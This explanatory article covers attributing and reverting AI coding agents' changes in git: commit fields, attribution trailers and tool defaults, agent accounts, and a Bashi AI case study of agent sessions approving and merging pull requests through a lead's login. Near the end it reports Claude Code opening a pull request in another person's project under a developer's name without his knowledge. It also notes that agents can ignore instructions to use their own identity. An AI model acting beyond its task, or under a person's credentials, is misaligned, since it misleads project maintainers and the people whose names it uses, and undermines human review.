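# Attributing and Reverting Changes Made by AI Agents in Version Control

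## How git records a change, and how an agent comes to make one

Version control software keeps the history of source code so that a team can look up an earlier state, compare two states, and undo a bad change. Most software teams use git. GitHub is the largest forge, a site that hosts repositories (projects together with their history) and lets people propose and discuss changes to them. Until recently, people wrote nearly all of those changes. AI coding agents now write a large share, often under a person's name, which complicates attribution, the recording of which agent, person and session produced a change. Teams notice this most after a bad deployment, when they want to find and undo an agent's changes. What they can find depends on what git stored at the time, which includes less about people than its history listings suggest.

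### What a commit holds

Git keeps history as a chain of commits. According to Git's documentation, each commit has five required parts: a snapshot of all the files, the ID of the parent commit or commits, an author with a time, a committer with a time, and a message. In stored form, an invented commit with shortened IDs looks like this:

```
tree 7c1e09
parent e52b4d
author Dana Ortiz <dana@example.com> 1791000000 +0000
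committer Dana Ortiz <dana@example.com> 1791000000 +0000

Round invoice totals to the nearest cent
```

The tree line identifies the snapshot, which covers the whole project and not only the lines Dana touched. When someone asks what a commit changed, git compares its snapshot with the parent's rather than looking up a stored difference. Storing snapshots takes less disk space than it might seem to. If Dana changes 2 files out of 1,000, git stores 2 new file contents and reuses the existing copies of the other 998. The parent line places the commit in the history. A project's first commit has no parent, an ordinary commit has one, and a merge commit, which joins separate lines of work, has two or more.

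The commit's own ID is missing from the listing because git computes it from the listing. The ID is a cryptographic hash, a fixed-length fingerprint of the contents. In *Git's hidden simplicity*, the blogger allvpv explains that git computes it by running the hash function SHA-1 over the word "commit", the length of the commit's text in bytes, a null character and the text itself, in that order. Because every line is included, changing one letter of the message, one second of a timestamp or one file in the snapshot produces a different hash, and git treats the result as a different commit.

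The command `git commit --amend` creates a new commit with the same parent as the old one, rather than editing the old one. The old commit stays reachable for a while through the reflog, a local log of where each branch has pointed, and git may delete the commit once its reflog entry expires. Because each commit includes its parent's hash, a team that wanted to add an agent's name to a commit from last March would also have to replace every later commit built on it.

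The two name lines in Dana's commit look redundant, and they usually are when one person writes and commits the work. Git's *Viewing the Commit History* defines the author as the person who originally wrote the work and the committer as the person who last applied it. The names differ when one developer sends in a patch and another applies it. King's *am* (2020), a commit to git's own source code, lists Jeff King as the author and Junio Hamano as the committer, who applied it about eight hours later. The commit fixes a bug in which git, under one option, put the author's email address where the committer's belonged.

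The author and committer names are text that software fills in. *git author and committer* (crgk, 2016) explains that Git takes them from a configuration file, unless an environment variable overrides the file or an argument such as `--author` overrides both. A later change to Git added separate author and committer settings for each repository. The person or program running the command can therefore set either name to anything. The hash then protects that name from later alteration, although nobody has checked that it is accurate. The standard history listing, `git log`, shows only the author, so a reader has to request a fuller format to see the committer.

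### From edit to deployment

Suppose Dana has changed the rounding code on her laptop. She stages the file, which adds it to the list of contents for the next commit, and then commits. The commit exists only on her machine, on a branch, which is a movable name for the latest commit in a line of work. When she pushes, git uploads the branch to the forge, which checks that the account she has logged in with may write there. That account is the pusher. The pusher may be neither the commit's author nor its committer, since Dana could push a commit that a colleague wrote and a third person applied. The commit object has no field for the pusher, and git does not share reflogs with remote copies of a repository, so any lasting record of who pushed has to come from the forge.

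She then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge her branch into the main one. Automated tests run, colleagues comment, and someone with write permission merges it. GitHub's *Pull request merges* describes three ways to merge, which leave very different histories.

With a merge commit, main receives every commit from Dana's branch under its original hash, plus one new commit that joins the two lines of work. This option preserves the history most faithfully but also clutters it the most.

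A squash merge combines all the commits in a pull request into one new commit on main, so a branch with four commits by Dana and five by an agent adds only one. GitHub drafts the new commit's message from the pull request's title, its description or the commit information, depending on the repository's settings, and the person merging can edit the draft. A note about the agent in one of the original commit messages may therefore not reach main. GitHub also warns that losing the original hashes makes some git commands harder to use.

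Rebase and merge copies each commit in order onto the end of main, without a merge commit, and the copies get new hashes. GitHub's version also rewrites the committer every time, while the ordinary `git rebase` command does not when the commits already sit on top of the right ancestor. After a rebase and merge on GitHub, the committer line describes the merge rather than the session in which someone first made the commit.

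Deployment comes last and happens outside git. A build system compiles and tests the code at some commit, and the team puts the result into service. One deployment can include many merged pull requests. A commit's required fields don't record whether it reached users, so a team that wants to trace a failure back to a commit needs a deployment record that links each build to a commit hash.

### Local agents and cloud agents

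*Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a large language model that runs in a loop towards a goal, with access to tools. A surrounding program, the harness, sends the model a description of the task. The model's reply may include a request to use a tool, for instance to read a file or run the tests. The harness carries out the request, sometimes after asking the user for permission, and adds the result to the exchange. The loop repeats until a reply indicates that the task is complete. Some agents have little more than a shell, the text interface through which developers run commands, but that is enough to use git, which is itself a command. At the end, the agent may commit the work or open a pull request, with a summary it writes.

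Older completion tools suggest a line or block of code inside the editor, and the developer commits it. Robbes and colleagues consider it essentially impossible to tell from a repository whether a developer used one. Agents leave more traces, but how many depends a good deal on where they run.

A local agent runs on the developer's own machine. When it runs `git commit` on Dana's machine, git reads her name from the same configuration file it uses for her own commits and records her as both author and committer. When the agent runs `git push` with her stored login, the forge records her as the pusher. This happens by default, without anyone intending to conceal the agent. Some local agents add a trailer, a structured line at the end of the commit message, that names the agent. Others add nothing. Amplifying (2026), a small independent tracker of agent output, observes that work done mainly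 in an editor often appears under the developer's own identity. Its *Coding Agents* (2026) places such agents in a "no public signature" category and warns that their absence means their work is invisible, not that they are little used.

A cloud agent runs on a provider's servers. GitHub's is Copilot cloud agent, formerly called Copilot coding agent. According to Visual Studio Code's *Explore Agentic Development*, it has access to the full repository and keeps working after the developer closes the editor. It pushes commits as it works, and the first may contain no changes. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) states that Copilot is the author of every commit and the person who set the task is the co-author, so Dana's name moves from the author line to the co-author line.

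Besides typing a prompt, developers can start this agent in several ways. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* mentions GitHub issues, security alerts, and automations that run on a schedule or in response to an event. A developer can also mention Copilot in a comment on an existing pull request, so a pull request opened by a person can contain an agent's commits. Dana cannot tell which kind of agent she is using just from the window she types in, because one cloud session can now move between GitHub's Copilot app, an editor, the command line and the web, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GitHub Universe*.

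### How many pull requests start with an agent

GitHub released its yearly activity report, *Octoverse* (2026), on 28 October 2026. More than 40% of September's pull requests began with an agent's first draft, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). There were 110 million of these pull requests, roughly six times the March figure. GitHub said activity picked up around June, as models and agent tools improved and cloud execution spread, but did not attribute the increase to any one cause. The report uses GitHub's own platform data, and its activity totals generally include private repositories, which outsiders cannot count.

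GitHub's definition is narrower than some coverage suggests. Rojas (2026) explains in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that GitHub counted pull requests whose first draft came from an agent it could detect. The reported share is therefore of pull requests, not lines of code, and GitHub treats detected use as a minimum. The definition doesn't support the headline's claim that agents "opened" all 110 million, because an agent can write the draft and leave Dana's account to open the pull request. A pull request that Dana began and an agent later extended would seem to fall outside the count.

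If 110 million was a little over 40% of the September total, that total was somewhat under 275 million. The March total works out to about 108 million. Pull requests with no detected agent must then have grown too, from around 90 million to perhaps 160 million. Part of that growth could be agent work that GitHub failed to detect, but there is no way to separate it out using the published totals.

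A pull request is also only a proposal, so the 40%, which refers to pull requests at their start, does not measure the agents' share of merged code. GitHub logged 1.3 billion merged pull requests in the year to 30 September, an average of 3.5 million a day. Rojas also reports that about 87% of agent-started pull requests change more than one file, compared with 79% of those without a detected agent, which may matter as much to anyone who has to undo the work later.

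### Four questions inside "who made this change?"

When people typed their own code, "who made this change?" could usually be treated as one question. With agents, it becomes four separate questions: who wrote the change, whose account was used to deliver it, who decided to accept it, and why it was made.

If Dana's local agent wrote the rounding fix, the author line still contains Dana's name. An agent commit is any commit whose content an agent wrote wholly or mainly, whether or not anything in the commit shows it. A marked commit is one with a visible sign of the agent's involvement. Dana's fix has no trailer, so it is an agent commit but not a marked one. Mixed work is even harder to attribute, because the author line holds only one name and cannot show that Dana rewrote a third of what the agent produced.

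Dana's account delivered the local agent's commit, however little of it she read. Copilot's account delivered the cloud agent's commit at Dana's request. GitHub is not consistent about the order in which it credits Copilot and the person who asked. The commit lists Copilot first and the person second, but since June 2026 automatically generated release notes have put the person first, "by" the developer "with" Copilot, as GitHub's *Generated release notes credit you for Copilot pull requests* (2026) shows. Before that, the notes credited Copilot alone.

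A change is accepted by whoever approved the pull request and whoever merged it, who may be different people. Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks* says that the developer who asked Copilot for a pull request cannot approve it, so if the repository requires reviews, someone else must approve it. A "merged" label does not always mean that someone decided to accept the pull request. GitHub also applies the label when the same commits reach the main branch by another route, such as a direct push, even if the pull request never satisfied the branch's protection rules.

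The reason for a change is the easiest of the four to lose. Comparing snapshots shows what changed, and the commit message, which the agent may have written, summarizes it. Neither includes the instruction Dana typed unless she or her tool added it. For its cloud agent, GitHub links each commit to the session log, a stored record of the agent's instructions and actions, so that reviewers can find out why Copilot made a change. Even with the log, the reason can be unclear when an agent runs automatically, such as every night or whenever someone opens an issue. The standing instruction may be months older than the commit, and the person who wrote it may never have had that change in mind.

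## Attribution lines in commit messages

When a local agent commits under Dana's name, the author and committer lines give no hint of it. Most tools that mark their work do so in the message instead. Suppose Dana had made her rounding fix with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on its default settings. The full message might look like this:

```
Round invoice totals to the nearest cent

The export dropped fractions of a cent, so some totals came
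out one cent below the sum of their lines.

Co-Authored-By: Claude Opus 5.5 <noreply@anthropic.com>
```

The first line is the subject, which short history listings show on its own. A paragraph of explanation follows, and the last line is the trailer. Git has no separate field for trailers, so when someone asks for them, it searches the last paragraph of the message for lines made of a key, a colon and a value. If Dana added a closing paragraph of ordinary prose, git would stop recognizing the trailer, although the text would still be there.

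The command `git log --format="%h %(trailers:key=Co-authored-by)"` prints each commit's short ID with its co-authors. It ignores capitalization in the key, so it also matches Anthropic's spelling. PeskyPotato (2026) points out in *Thoughts on disclosing AI usage through commits* that Git could parse trailers long before anyone used them for AI. Git does not check that a listed co-author exists or took part in the work.

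GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket use this key to display a commit's co-authors, according to Vaughan's *Codex CLI Commit Attribution*. GitHub also matches the email address to an account, which is why Claude can appear in a repository's list of contributors, as the blog VelvetShark shows. The trailer is easier to miss for someone reading the code itself, because `git blame`, which labels each line of a file with the commit and author that last changed it, would show only Dana's name.

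### What the common trailers mean

The Co-authored-by trailer began as a GitHub convention for people who worked on a commit together. *"Authored by" and "Co-authored" tags*, an unofficial draft from the Apache Software Foundation, allows it for another person who contributed meaningfully, for instance by designing the change, reviewing it or writing part of it. The draft also allows it for an AI tool, as a record of where the code came from and not as a legal claim. Readers therefore need to know a project's convention to tell whether the trailer credits a person with shared authorship or records that a program was involved.

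Contributors to the Linux kernel and many other projects add a Signed-off-by line to certify the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that they have the right to submit the code under the project's license. The line does not identify who wrote the code, since a maintainer who passes on someone else's patch also adds one. The kernel's rules bar agents from adding the line because only a person can certify the statement.

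Assisted-by is the kernel's trailer for AI tools. It gives the agent's name, the model version and, optionally, any specialized analysis tools:

```
Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse
```

Coccinelle and sparse are programs that search C code for patterns and errors. Contributors leave out everyday tools such as git, compilers and editors. The format has no email address, so a forge can't match the agent to an account and doesn't list it among the contributors.

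Generated-by is a stronger label because it means that a tool produced the content rather than helped with it. Projects have not agreed on how much a person may rewrite before the label becomes inaccurate. If an agent drafted Dana's fix and she rewrote a third of it, Assisted-by would be the safer description. Under the kernel's rules she would also add her own Signed-off-by, so the message would record the tool and the person responsible for the code.

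### What the tools add by default

The main local tools have different defaults, so the same work can be committed with or without an attribution trailer, depending on which tool Dana uses.

| Tool | Trailer by default | Where to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | `Co-Authored-By:` with the model's name | `attribution` in a settings file |
| Codex | None | `codex_git_commit`, then `commit_attribution` |
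| Cursor | `Made-with: Cursor` | Separate settings for the editor and the command line |
| Copilot in Visual Studio Code | None since release 1.119 | `git.addAICoAuthor` |

Claude Code's trailer names the model in use when the commit is made, according to Anthropic's *Settings reference*. If a developer writes a fix with one model and switches to another before committing, the trailer names only the second. If a subagent (a helper started by the main agent) makes the commit, the trailer names the subagent's model. Claude Code writes plain "Claude" when it cannot confirm the version, and "Claude Code" when it cannot match the model to any Claude model.

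Users can replace the line by setting `attribution.commit` to other text, or remove it by setting an empty string. Setting `attribution` to `false` removes every mark, including the text that Claude Code adds to pull request descriptions, but this requires version 2.1.281 or later. Older versions reject the value and ignore the whole user, project or local settings file that contains it, including any other settings in it. An older key, `includeCoAuthoredBy`, still works unless someone sets the commit or pull request text under `attribution`.

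A team that wants trailers on every commit can put the setting in the repository, but that only sets a default. According to Anthropic's documentation, each developer's personal settings file for a project overrides the shared one, and a command-line option overrides both for one session. Managed settings, which an organization deploys to its machines, override all of these. A written instruction to Claude about attribution also overrides the configured commit line, unless that line comes from managed settings.

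Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, adds no attribution line unless the user turns on an experimental feature, `codex_git_commit`, which the May 2026 version of OpenAI's *Config basics* lists as off by default. When the feature is on, Codex uses the name "Codex" with an OpenAI address, and the user can change or turn off the attribution with `commit_attribution`, according to OpenAI's *Sample Configuration*. Vaughan describes the trailer as present whenever `commit_attribution` is unset, which conflicts with OpenAI's documentation. A researcher's post on OpenAI's forum, *Does OpenAI Codex add any default commit-level metadata in Git workflows?*, fits the documentation better, since the Codex commits in that researcher's data appeared to carry no attribution.

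Cursor, a code editor built around an agent, uses its own key. Its editor and command-line agents add "Made-with: Cursor", according to a reply in its forum thread *Fix auto commit ammend of cursor to match Linux kernel recommendations*. Another thread, *Attribution settings not working*, explains that Cursor stores the editor and command-line opt-outs separately, so Dana could turn the line off in the editor and still find it on commits from the command line. The same reply acknowledges a bug that made Cursor ignore both opt-outs inside JetBrains editors or Zed.

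Cursor's cloud agents ignore the editor's attribution setting. They commit as "Cursor Agent" and list the user as co-author, as a Cursor employee explains in *Commit attribution opt-out ignored*. The first thread describes the reverse, with Cursor as the co-author, so a search for this agent's work should cover both the author and co-author fields. GitHub's cloud agent also credits the person as co-author. It links to the session log in an `Agent-Logs-Url` trailer, which GitHub introduced in March 2026.

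### Three defaults in three releases

Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, has a setting called `git.addAICoAuthor`, which adds "Co-authored-by: Copilot" to commits. The setting was off by default until 16 April 2026, when a member of the editor's team merged a pull request that changed the default to `all`. That value covers any AI involvement, including inline completions, so accepting one suggested line could make Copilot a co-author of the entire commit. The news site It's FOSS reports that Microsoft gave users no release note or other notice of the change.

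Release 1.117 shipped with the new default. Release 1.118, which began to reach users on 29 April, narrowed it to `chatAndAgent`, which excludes inline completions. Release 1.119 returned the default to `off` on 6 May.

Many users objected because the line was false. TechRadar's *That is unacceptable in a professional development workflow* reports that some found Copilot credited on commits where they had not used it, and after they had turned off its chat features. Microsoft acknowledged a bug that added the line even when a user had disabled all AI features. In version 1.119, it made the setting that disables AI features override the attribution setting.

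People also objected to losing control of their own messages. heise online's *WTF* describes users who deleted the line by hand and found it back in the message after publishing the commit. Others complained mainly about the lack of communication. These complaints would also have applied to an accurate trailer, although the false trailers probably did more to discredit the idea.

The editor update could not correct existing commits. A project on the forge of 3GPP, the body that develops mobile network standards, opened an issue titled *Revert commit message due to a bug in VS code* to remove the line from one commit, identified by its hash. Correcting that message also means replacing every later commit built on it, so projects that consider this too much trouble will keep the false credit.

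The episode also complicates later searches. A Copilot trailer from late April 2026 may reflect an agent's work, a single completion or no Copilot use, and the absence of a trailer a month earlier is little evidence about whether Copilot was used. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites the changing default as one reason that the presence of a mark depends on tool settings as well as on who did the work.

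### How a trailer goes missing

A developer can turn the trailer off, which affects only new commits. Claude trailers may therefore stop partway through a commit history, even if the developer used the agent more than ever after that point.

The trailer can also be missing when the setting is on. Vaughan explains that OpenAI first tried a hook, a script that git runs while preparing a commit message. The version it adopted in February 2026 instead uses the prompt to tell the model to write the trailer. Models usually follow such an instruction, but this isn't guaranteed. If Dana lets Codex edit the files and then types `git commit` herself, the commit gets no trailer because the model doesn't write the message.

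Some developers close that gap by hand. In *How and why I attribute LLM-derived code*, Tanna describes committing agent-written code personally and adding a Co-authored-by line with the model's name. The address field contains Tanna's own email address, with a tag for the provider, so that a person still takes responsibility as the author. Tanna previously marked individual functions with code comments, but these were hard to keep accurate as later edits replaced the original lines.

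Amending a commit message can remove the trailer as easily as it can fix a typo, and the replacement commit shows no sign that the trailer was ever there. In the thread *Allow disabling "Made-with*, one Cursor user described amending or rebasing commits outside the editor just to remove Cursor's line.

Squash merges can unintentionally remove trailers. The clearest account comes from Segal, Segal and colleagues' November 2026 study of security patches, *Agents on the Patch Path*. They followed links from GitHub's reviewed security advisories, which are public notices of vulnerabilities, to the commits cited there, and looked for marks of an agent on those commits. They searched only the history of each repository's default branch, usually main, so they saw what was left after merging.

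A squash may keep or drop the trailers from the original commits, depending on how the forge or the person merging writes the new message. A plain rebase copies each message unchanged, so the rebasing risk that Segal and colleagues also mention comes mainly from editing during the rebase.

They found direct attribution to an agent for 448 advisories. The commit message supplied evidence for 447 of them, while an agent's name in the author or committer field did so for only four. They did not measure how many other trailers had already been lost, because a commit that lost its trailer in a squash looks like any other unmarked commit.

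Segal and colleagues advise maintainers to preserve attribution when they squash-merge. On GitHub, maintainers could set the repository to draft the squash message from the commit information, and whoever merges could check that the trailers are still in the last paragraph. If the repository uses the pull request's description instead, Claude Code's sentence saying it generated the pull request may reach main. A search for trailers would miss that sentence because it is plain text.

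### How a trailer becomes wrong

Squashing can also make a trailer cover too much. Renovate, a tool that updates software dependencies, uses squash merges. Tanna notes that one Co-authored-by line then associates the whole pull request with a model, including any commits a person wrote alone. Tanna's remedy is to divide the work into smaller pull requests so that each trailer covers less code.

Vaughan suggests a hook as a backstop for teams that need a trailer however a developer makes the commit. The hook has a similar weakness because it adds Codex's name to every commit in the repository, including those Dana writes alone. This prevents missing trailers, but the false ones make the search results longer and less useful.

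A trailer that is accurate about the commit may also mislead readers about who wrote the code. Dana could write the fix herself and ask Claude Code to summarize and commit it. Under the default settings, the commit message would name Claude as co-author, although Claude had written only the message. For this reason, Segal and colleagues treat every such line as a declaration. The line does not establish how much code the agent produced or whether a person rewrote it, and anyone can type a false one.

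Matching by name can confuse people with agents. Devin, for example, is both a coding agent and a common first name. Segal and colleagues checked the 498 advisories that their rules had flagged and rejected 29, all because the rules had matched one of two human co-authors named Devin. One of the two appeared in 32 advisories, four of which stayed in the study because their commits also had an explicit "AI-assisted" statement. Matching the full email address would avoid some of these errors, but only for tools that always use the same address.

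### Whether to name the agent at all

Some developers object to naming an agent in a commit message, even when the trailer would be accurate. They mainly argue that authors must be accountable for their work, and an agent can't be. *AI attribution belongs in the docs, not the commit* (Cockayne, 2026) compares a commit to a signature on a contract and documentation to a film's credits. In this view, the person who approves a change is responsible for all of it, whoever wrote it, so the commit should name only people.

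Cockayne does credit agents elsewhere. His project go-tool-base has a command that uses a model to write reference pages, and a user complained that it listed the model as a page's author in place of a person. Cockayne agreed that replacing the person was a bug, but he kept the model as an additional author after the humans and let projects turn off AI credit. He also credits agents in specifications and reports, and describes his rule for commits as a matter of accountability, not concealment. The agent he uses adds a trailer by default, and he repeated the instruction to omit it in session after session before adding it to his global instructions.

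The Apache draft takes a milder position, based on copyright. It cites a 2025 US appeals court decision, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, as holding that only natural persons can be authors. It recommends "authored-by" for the person who made the creative choices and suggests "ai-assisted-by" for the tool, because that wording doesn't imply that the tool is a legal author or a human colleague. The draft leaves the choice to each project. The "authored-by" line seems redundant in git, which already has an author field, but a separate key for the tool removes the ambiguity in Co-authored-by.

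The kernel's Assisted-by line does the same, which counters much of Cockayne's argument. A kernel commit can have the person's signature in a Signed-off-by line and credit the agent in an Assisted-by line, so naming the tool takes no responsibility away from the person. Cockayne's comparison is more persuasive for projects without a sign-off line, where being named in a commit is the closest thing to signing it.

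Assisted-by does less to satisfy people who see these lines as advertising. PeskyPotato discusses a post by one of them, another developer named Akseli, who thinks a mention in the merge request is enough where a project requires disclosure. PeskyPotato agrees that the trailer promotes the vendor but wants it anyway, partly to identify and avoid projects that rely heavily on AI. A generic line such as "AI-assisted" would avoid the promotion, but a team could not use it to find out which tool causes the most trouble. The specific tool already can't be identified in 31 of the advisories that Segal and colleagues found.

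The main reason to keep the line is that a team may need it later. Spinellis, in *Documenting AI-generated code commits*, argues that a record can help diagnose a fault discovered long after the code was written, and then locate other faults with the same cause. It can also guide reviewers, since people and AI tend to fail in different ways. Similarly, a Cursor user argues in *Co-author added without consent and can't be turned off!?* that the trailer could help a team find and correct bad code that had slipped in through poor use of AI.

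A commit message serves that purpose better than a note in the merge request because it stays in the repository when a project changes hosts. Tanna points to Zig, a programming language project that was moving away from GitHub and would lose any information stored only in its pull requests. Horikawa and colleagues add that detection software cannot recover removed attribution reliably enough to replace recorded attribution, and they urge agent makers to record it when the commit is made.

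Cockayne's rule settles who must deal with a failure but leaves that person with less information. If one of his releases failed and he suspected an agent's work, he could not find the agent's commits by searching his commit messages. A credit in a specification would show that an agent had helped with the design, but not which commits it wrote.

Tietze (2025), in *Be Honest When Claude Code Writes Your Software*, would name Claude as the commit's author instead of only crediting it in a trailer. He reasons that a developer who lets Claude write the commit message probably wants it to summarize changes the developer did not come up with. The agent's name would then appear in `git log` and `git blame` without a special search. Because the author field holds only one name, this works best for commits that contain no human work, and the responsible person's name has to go somewhere else.

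Spinellis proposes a fuller record, with separate lines such as `AI-Tool`, `AI-Model` and `AI-Role` for the program, the model and the kind of work, such as code generation or bug fixing. Further lines can hold the prompts. In his example, the message includes a developer's request to Codex for a small space below a title and a second request for a larger one, which is more than most people would want to read about a two-pixel change.

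He therefore suggests git notes as an alternative. A note is text that git attaches to a commit without changing the commit or its hash, so a team could add one months after the commit was made. Git does not push notes by default, though, so unless the team shares them, they stay on the machine where they were written.

Spinellis considers it most important that a project use one form consistently. A search for "Co-authored-by" will miss Cursor's "Made-with", the kernel's "Assisted-by" and his own "AI-Tool". A team that lets each developer keep a tool's default needs to search for all of these, and for any earlier spellings those tools used.

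## Agents with their own accounts, and agents that use a person's account

A commit trailer is only as reliable as whoever writes the message. The forge separately records which account opened, approved and merged a pull request, and editing a commit message does not change that record. If an agent has its own account, the record distinguishes its actions from a developer's, but if it uses the developer's login, everything it does on the forge appears under the developer's name.

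### How an agent gets an account

On GitHub, a team can give an agent a machine account or install it as an app. A machine account works much like a person's, with its own username and repository access, but only carries out automated tasks. GitHub's terms of service, effective April 2026, require a person to create the account, accept the terms for it and take responsibility for its actions. Each person may keep one free machine account in addition to a free personal one.

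A GitHub App does not need a user account. Whoever installs it chooses which repositories it can reach and what it may do there, so an app can be allowed to read code but not edit it. It logs in with a token, a string of characters that replaces a password and expires after a short time. The app can act independently or for a user, and GitHub shows when it acted on a user's behalf. It stays installed if the person who set it up leaves the organization.

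In June 2026, GitHub (2026) opened this route to agents from other companies. After an administrator installs one of these "agent apps", a developer can assign it an issue, mention it in a pull request comment or pick it from a list of agents.

A local agent with a machine account needs two separate settings, because the name in a commit is independent of the account that pushes it. In *Agent Identity for Git Commits*, Poehnelt sets the author and committer through environment variables for each commit and selects the bot's own login key for each push. If Dana's agent used only the first setting, its commits would carry the bot's name, but GitHub would record her as the pusher. With both settings, `git log --author=my-bot` lists the agent's work, and her own settings don't change.

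Poehnelt puts these commands in a file of instructions for the agent. This is the weak point, because an agent that skips them uses the developer's name and login, which are still on the machine. Poehnelt acknowledges that the proper solution is to run the agent somewhere without the developer's credentials, but jokes that nobody has time for it.

### Two names on Copilot's commits

Copilot's cloud agent avoids this problem because it never has the developer's login. If Dana assigned her rounding fix to Copilot, the history would show something like this:

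```
Author: Copilot

    Round invoice totals to the nearest cent

    Co-authored-by: Dana Ortiz <dana@example.com>
    Agent-Logs-Url: (link to the session log)
```

Here the co-author line records only that Dana started the task, as GitHub's *Application card* explains. She may not have written or even read any of the code.

Copilot's access is also narrower than Dana's. It responds only to people with write access to the repository, and it can push to only one branch, either an existing pull request's branch or a new one whose name begins with `copilot/`. It cannot push to main, so its work needs another step, normally a merge, to reach main. Copilot has signed its commits since April 2026 (GitHub, *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits*, 2026).

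GitLab's agents use a token that combines the identity of the person who made the request with that of a service account, GitLab's term for an account that does automated work. An action succeeds only if both the person and the service account have access. According to GitLab's *Composite identity*, the service account opens the merge request (GitLab's version of a pull request), but the merge request names the person as its author. GitLab reasons that, for compliance purposes, asking an AI system to write code is equivalent to writing it.

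GitLab's developer guide, also titled *Composite Identity*, gives a more practical reason. By default, GitLab stops people from approving their own merge requests. If the service account were the author, Dana could ask an agent for a change and then approve it herself. According to *Review output from Copilot*, GitHub addresses the same problem by not counting Dana's approval toward the required number.

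For commits that a GitLab agent pushes through git, the service account is the author and the person is the committer. Searching commits can therefore find agent work that a list of merge requests by author would miss, since that list would show only people. The activity feed may also name the person instead of the agent. *Duo Agent Platform*, an issue in GitLab's own tracker, describes a feed that showed the person as a commit's author where the developers expected the service account. The agent had used its own name in the commit, but the feed took the name from the token.

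### An agent with the lead's login at Bashi AI

No agent at Bashi AI, a London startup, had its own GitHub account, and most worked through one person's account. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) measured how much the resulting record could show. Bashi AI makes software that reads borrowers' financial documents for credit funds. Its engineering team has three members, including Adam Manji, the technical lead. Everyone used Claude Code.

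The lead ran many sessions in parallel, all through the lead's login. Some wrote code, one reviewed colleagues' pull requests and submitted approvals, and another ran the merges. The company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, an outside examination of its security controls, and planned to show that someone other than the author had approved each code change.

The study covers all 786 pull requests merged into the product's repository between 21 July and 16 October 2026. Manji compared GitHub's records with the session transcripts on the lead's machine. The transcripts went back only to 14 September because Claude Code deletes old ones.

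| Origin of the pull request | Merged |
|---|---|
| Any account, with an explicit agent mark | 229 |
| Lead's account, no mark | 428 |
| An engineer's account, no mark | 66 |
| Dependency-update bot | 63 |

Manji associates the first two groups, 657 pull requests, with agents. A search for marks would have found only 229 of them, or 35%. Manji inferred that agents were involved in the other 428 because sessions opened nearly all of the lead's pull requests. This could be checked against transcripts for 342 of the 428, and in 330 cases the transcripts contained the command that opened the pull request. The inference therefore seems sound, although the 428 may include a few pull requests that the lead opened by hand. The count shows only that an agent was involved, not how much of the code it wrote.

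Marks were least common on pull requests from the lead's account, where agents did the most work. That account opened 487 pull requests, and by subtraction only 59 of them carried a mark, compared with 170 of the 236 from the engineers' accounts. Only some of the lead's sessions added co-author trailers. The study counted a mark anywhere in a pull request's description or its original commits. Because the team's merge script squashed those commits, a search of main alone might have found fewer marks.

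### Who approved the 71 merges

From 3 October, the team merged 263 pull requests into main, not counting the dependency bot's. Each had passed its required check and had an approval from an account other than the author's. An engineer's account gave that approval for 192 of them. For the other 71 (27%), the only valid approval came from the lead's account, and an agent session had submitted it.

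Those 71 changes came from the engineers' accounts, and 57 of them had their own agent marks. For these 57, GitHub's record shows one person proposing the change and another approving it, but the marks and transcripts show that agents were involved in both steps. By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 changes had reached production.

The lead had set this up deliberately. The reviewing session examined a colleague's pull request, confirmed that the tests had passed on the current version, and approved it through the lead's account. Sometimes the lead had already decided, and the session only submitted the decision. At other times the lead left the decision to a session told to look for faults.

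GitHub stored the same information whether the lead or a session made the decision: the account, the version of the code, the verdict and the time. It has no field for who made the decision, and the login did not identify that person or session because the lead and the sessions shared it. The transcripts contain the session's review and the command that submitted the approval, but they don't show whether the lead had read the change. The lead kept no list of who made each decision, and so could not tell them apart afterwards. Manji avoids calling these 71 cases missing human decisions, because a person may have made many of them.

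The merges have the same gap. From 28 September, the technical lead's account carried out 317 of the 332 merges that did not involve the bot. Manji traced 262 to a session's command or script, and 24 more to sessions that had set a pull request to merge automatically. One session merged seven pull requests in 58 seconds, and the history lists them all as merges by the lead.

Agents also did some of the work behind the 192 merges with an engineer's approval. One engineer described using agents to read the changes, run the tests and draft the review, then checking the findings and deciding what to post. That approval also doesn't show that a person read every line, but the engineer can at least explain what it meant.

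The data come from one company with one repository and three people, and the 263 merges cover only two weeks. The lead directed the agents, chose which incidents to record, managed the two engineers who answered the survey, and wrote the paper with Claude's help. No auditor has assessed the evidence. These problems affect the choice of incidents more than the counts, which come from GitHub's records and saved transcripts. A hand check of 30 matches between session commands and GitHub events found one error. The 27% reflects an unusual habit of delegating approvals and is weak evidence about other teams, but any agent that approves through a person's login would leave the same ambiguous record.

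Agents can also approve pull requests under their own names. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes an option, off by default, that lets Copilot's approvals count toward the number a repository requires. A team may think this unwise, but the approval is clearly attributed to Copilot rather than to the team lead.

Manji recommends giving agents separate identities but warns that this is not enough on GitHub, where an account that can open pull requests can also review them. Manji proposes requiring approval from a code owner (a reviewer listed in a file in the repository) and listing only people in that file. An approval from a login that no agent can use would then be good evidence that the person it belongs to made the decision. Three days after the study ended, Bashi AI had not yet made this change.

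### A pull request its named author knew nothing about

The lead at Bashi AI knew that agents were using the account. In *The Attribution Problem*, by contrast, kody-w describes learning weeks later that an agent had contributed to someone else's project in his name. Claude Code had written 338 lines for programmer Steve Yegge's project Gastown, copied the repository, pushed a branch and opened a pull request. The project merged the pull request on 25 January 2026.

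The pull request's description included the label "Generated with Claude Code". The commit's author, the pull request's account and the project's contributor list were all recorded as kody-w or included him. None of this showed whether anyone had asked for the contribution. The public record would look the same if he had requested it, so the claim that he knew nothing about it rests on his own statement. He does not explain in his post which instruction, if any, led Claude Code to Gastown.

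If the agent had used its own account, the work would have carried the right name, but a co-author line naming the session's owner could still have credited him with a request he never made. Limiting the agent's access would have helped more. GitHub says Copilot's cloud agent can change only the repository someone specifies when starting the task, so it could not have made this contribution from a task in one of his own repositories.

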